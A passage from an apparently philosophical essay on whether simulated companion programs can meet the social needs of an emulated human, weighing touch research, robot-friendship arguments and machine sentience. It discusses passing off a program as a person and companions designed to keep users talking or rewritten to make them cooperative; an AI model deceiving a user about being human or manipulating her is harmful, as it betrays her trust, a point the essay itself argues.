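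A simulated companion in a virtual garden could also hold the woman's hand. In 2024, Julian Packheiser and colleagues combined 137 studies that compared touch with no touch, where the touch ranged from massage to contact with robots and objects. Touch from robots and objects improved physical health about as much as human touch did, by an average of 0.56 standard deviations compared with 0.51. It improved mental health clearly less, by 0.34 compared with 0.58.

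This resembles the partial relief that mice got from the fur-lined tunnel. Part of the benefit of touch seems to come from pressure and warmth on the skin, and part may come from the person who provides it. But the studies compared different treatments given to different people, and a robot's hug is rarely as good as a person's. A virtual body could remove this difference in quality by giving the woman's skin exactly the sensations of a human hand. If the simulated hand still comforted her less than a real one, the most likely reason would be what she believed about it.

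### Telling her or not

This is a problem for the second step of the argument. If comfort depends partly on belief, a program can affect her exactly as a person would only if she believes it is a person. The laboratory must then either tell her the truth, which may make the companion less comforting, or deceive her about whether anyone is there.

Deceiving her would be worse than hiring the actor who imitated her sister, because the actor was at least a real person. Believing in the program could also lead her to act against her own interests. She might turn down the schoolteacher's invitation because her simulated friend seemed unhappy, or agree to a difficult experiment to spare him one. The deception might also fail. Most of the people De Freitas and colleagues tried to fool saw through the deception within 15 minutes. A better program would fool more people for longer, but the woman would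 have years to notice something odd.

If she caught the laboratory passing off a program as a person, she would have reason to doubt everyone else. Rubin and colleagues found that people who suspected an AI had helped write replies labelled as human found those replies less empathic and supportive. A secretly simulated companion could therefore make her real visitors less comforting. She might spend her sister's next call testing whether it was really her sister.

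One possible solution is to ask for her consent first. People who join a drug trial agree not to know whether they are taking the drug, and few would say that the researchers wrong them. The woman might likewise agree to live among some people and some programs without knowing which were which, or to forget the difference, as Yampolskiy suggests. But unlike a patient in a drug trial, she couldn't withdraw if she had forgotten the agreement, so an independent outsider would have to remind her of it at fixed intervals and ask whether she wanted to go on. Her consent would also mean little if she gave it after a year alone.

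Another reply is that knowing the truth need not spoil much. The people in the AI companion experiments mostly knew they were talking to an AI and felt better anyway. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* argues that attitudes towards AI can change, and that the value of empathy doesn't depend only on what the recipient thinks of the empathiser. An emulated woman might be less prejudiced against software than most people because she is software herself. But the point about value also counts against simulated companions. If a parent's love is worth something even to a child who doesn't recognise it, a program's lack of love may matter even to someone who doesn't notice it.

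Telling her is the better choice. She loses some comfort, though apparently not all of it, and she can still trust everyone else. Telling her also means giving up the claim that the program affects her just as a person would.

### The Sparrows and Danaher

Philosophers have had much the same argument about robots for older people. Robert and Linda Sparrow argued in 2006 that robots can't meet the emotional needs of people in care homes, because robots can't care about anyone. In their view, people want to be loved and looked after, and merely believing that they are is no substitute. Robert Sparrow had earlier written that owners of robot pets must deceive themselves about what the pets are to benefit much from them, and that people have at least a weak duty to see the world accurately.

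He probably overstates how much the benefit depends on a mistake. People cry over novels without thinking the characters exist, and someone can enjoy stroking a robot seal while knowing it is a machine. But the Sparrows also predicted that robots would leave residents with less human contact, because care homes would use them to save on staff. This objection holds even if every resident knows the robots are machines. A laboratory with a popular companion program would find it harder to justify paying an engineer to stay and talk.

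John Danaher argued in 2019 that a robot could be a friend in Aristotle's deepest sense, in which friends wish each other well for their own sakes. Critics object that a robot has no inner life, or none of the right kind. Danaher answered that we can't look inside human friends either. We judge that they care about us from what they say and do over time, so if a robot consistently did the same things, we would have the same grounds for calling it a friend. He added that robots that fell short of this could still be useful or pleasant friends, and could complement friendships between people.

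The disagreement is mostly about what behaviour can show. When the schoolteacher comforts the woman, she has evidence beyond his words that he cares, because he has a copy of a human brain like hers, and people with such brains often care about each other. A companion program may say the same words because its designers wanted her to keep talking to it, so its warmth is weaker evidence of concern. Danaher is right that nobody has direct access to another mind, but people can know how a companion came to behave as it does, and this can be a good reason to trust one more than the other.

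If consistent behaviour is enough to make a program a true friend, as Danaher argues, it is presumably also enough to show that the program has interests of its own. An operator could not then use his argument to count the program as company while still treating it as equipment.

### Too crude or too good

This is a version of the difficulty Kent mentioned. A crude companion will probably fail, since the woman will notice that it agrees with everything and has no life of its own. A companion good enough to satisfy her for years might need lasting goals, moods and a view of itself, and might then be able to feel. If it could, the laboratory would owe it a social floor too, and would again be making minds to keep other minds company.

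A companion may be able to talk like a person without working like one, as the language model trained on a diary could. It also has to convince only one woman, and only while she is there. It doesn't need to have had a childhood if it can answer her questions about one, and it can stop running when she leaves the garden. De Freitas and colleagues assume that their chatbot felt nothing, and it still made people feel heard.

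It is hard to know how long a chatbot that feels nothing could remain good company. Pleasing someone for 15 minutes is easier than still being good company after ten years, when the person has heard the chatbot's stories and wants to know why it changed its mind. Clever design might achieve this without any feeling. But the chatbot's builders probably won't be able to tell whether it feels anything, because there is no agreed test for feeling in software, and a companion that is good at seeming to feel would be especially hard to judge.

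As a partial safeguard, Ziesche and Yampolskiy suggest giving every emulated person an extra sense that would register computational signs of suffering in the characters she dealt with. If the signs passed a threshold, she would have to stop whatever was causing them, and software could stop her if she refused. They prefer internal signs to behaviour because a character that felt nothing could still act as though it were in pain.

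Ziesche and Yampolskiy show more concern for simulated characters than other writers do. But their proposal depends on knowing which computations amount to suffering, and if the laboratory knew that, it could avoid building companions that ran them. They also admit that the extra sense would miss suffering that the person hadn't caused. A companion left running while the woman spent a month with the schoolteacher might be bored or lonely, and the proposal would not require her extra sense to detect it.

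Until there is a better test of whether a companion feels anything, a cautious laboratory should keep its companions fairly simple, without lasting goals or distress of their own, and switch them off when nobody is using them. This should lower the risk of creating a mind by accident. It will also make the companions less satisfying, and so harder to justify as anyone's only social contact.

### Supplement, stopgap and only company

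A program is easiest to defend as a supplement, for an emulated woman who already has the schoolteacher and her sister's letters. It could play cards with her at three in the morning, or keep her occupied during the hours she waits for her sister to reply. The laboratory should tell her what the program is, let her switch it off, and not count time with it towards the floor for social contact. Otherwise the laboratory would have a reason to cancel an hour with somebody else for every hour she spent with the program. The laboratory should also check whether she sees less of other people after the program arrives, since this might be the first sign that it is replacing them.

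A stopgap is for times when no one else is available, such as when the schoolteacher's server has failed. In the experiment with five activities, people who sat alone doing nothing became lonelier, whereas those with a chatbot felt better. Some people report much larger benefits. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), 3 per cent of users of the companion app Replika said in one study that it had helped keep them from killing themselves. These are self-reports, and nobody can know what would have happened without the app. But it would be cruel to withhold a program from someone in despair because it wasn't a real friend.

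Still, a laboratory has less excuse for relying on a stopgap than a prison or a care home, because it can usually pause her, if she agrees, until the schoolteacher is back. If it leaves her running fast with only a program to talk to, a repair that takes a weekend could last years for her. Any time limit should therefore be measured in the time she experiences, and the laboratory should have to show what it is doing to find her real company.

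On present evidence, a program would not be enough as her only company. No trial has tested this, and existing trials give little sign that chatbots reduce loneliness for longer than a few hours. She would have nobody to help and nobody who could be glad to see her. The laboratory would also control the program, and could rewrite it to make her more cooperative or read everything she confided to it. If the schoolteacher thinks the laboratory is treating her badly, he can take her side, but the program can do so only if the laboratory allows it.

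Some people find others exhausting, and an emulated woman with plenty of willing visitors might still prefer to spend her evenings with a simulated character who never sulks. The laboratory should respect that choice, as it would respect a wish to live as a hermit. Yudkowsky's regret about where such choices might lead humanity would be no reason to overrule her. But the laboratory should keep inviting her to see real people, and make sure some remain willing to visit, in case she changes her mind.
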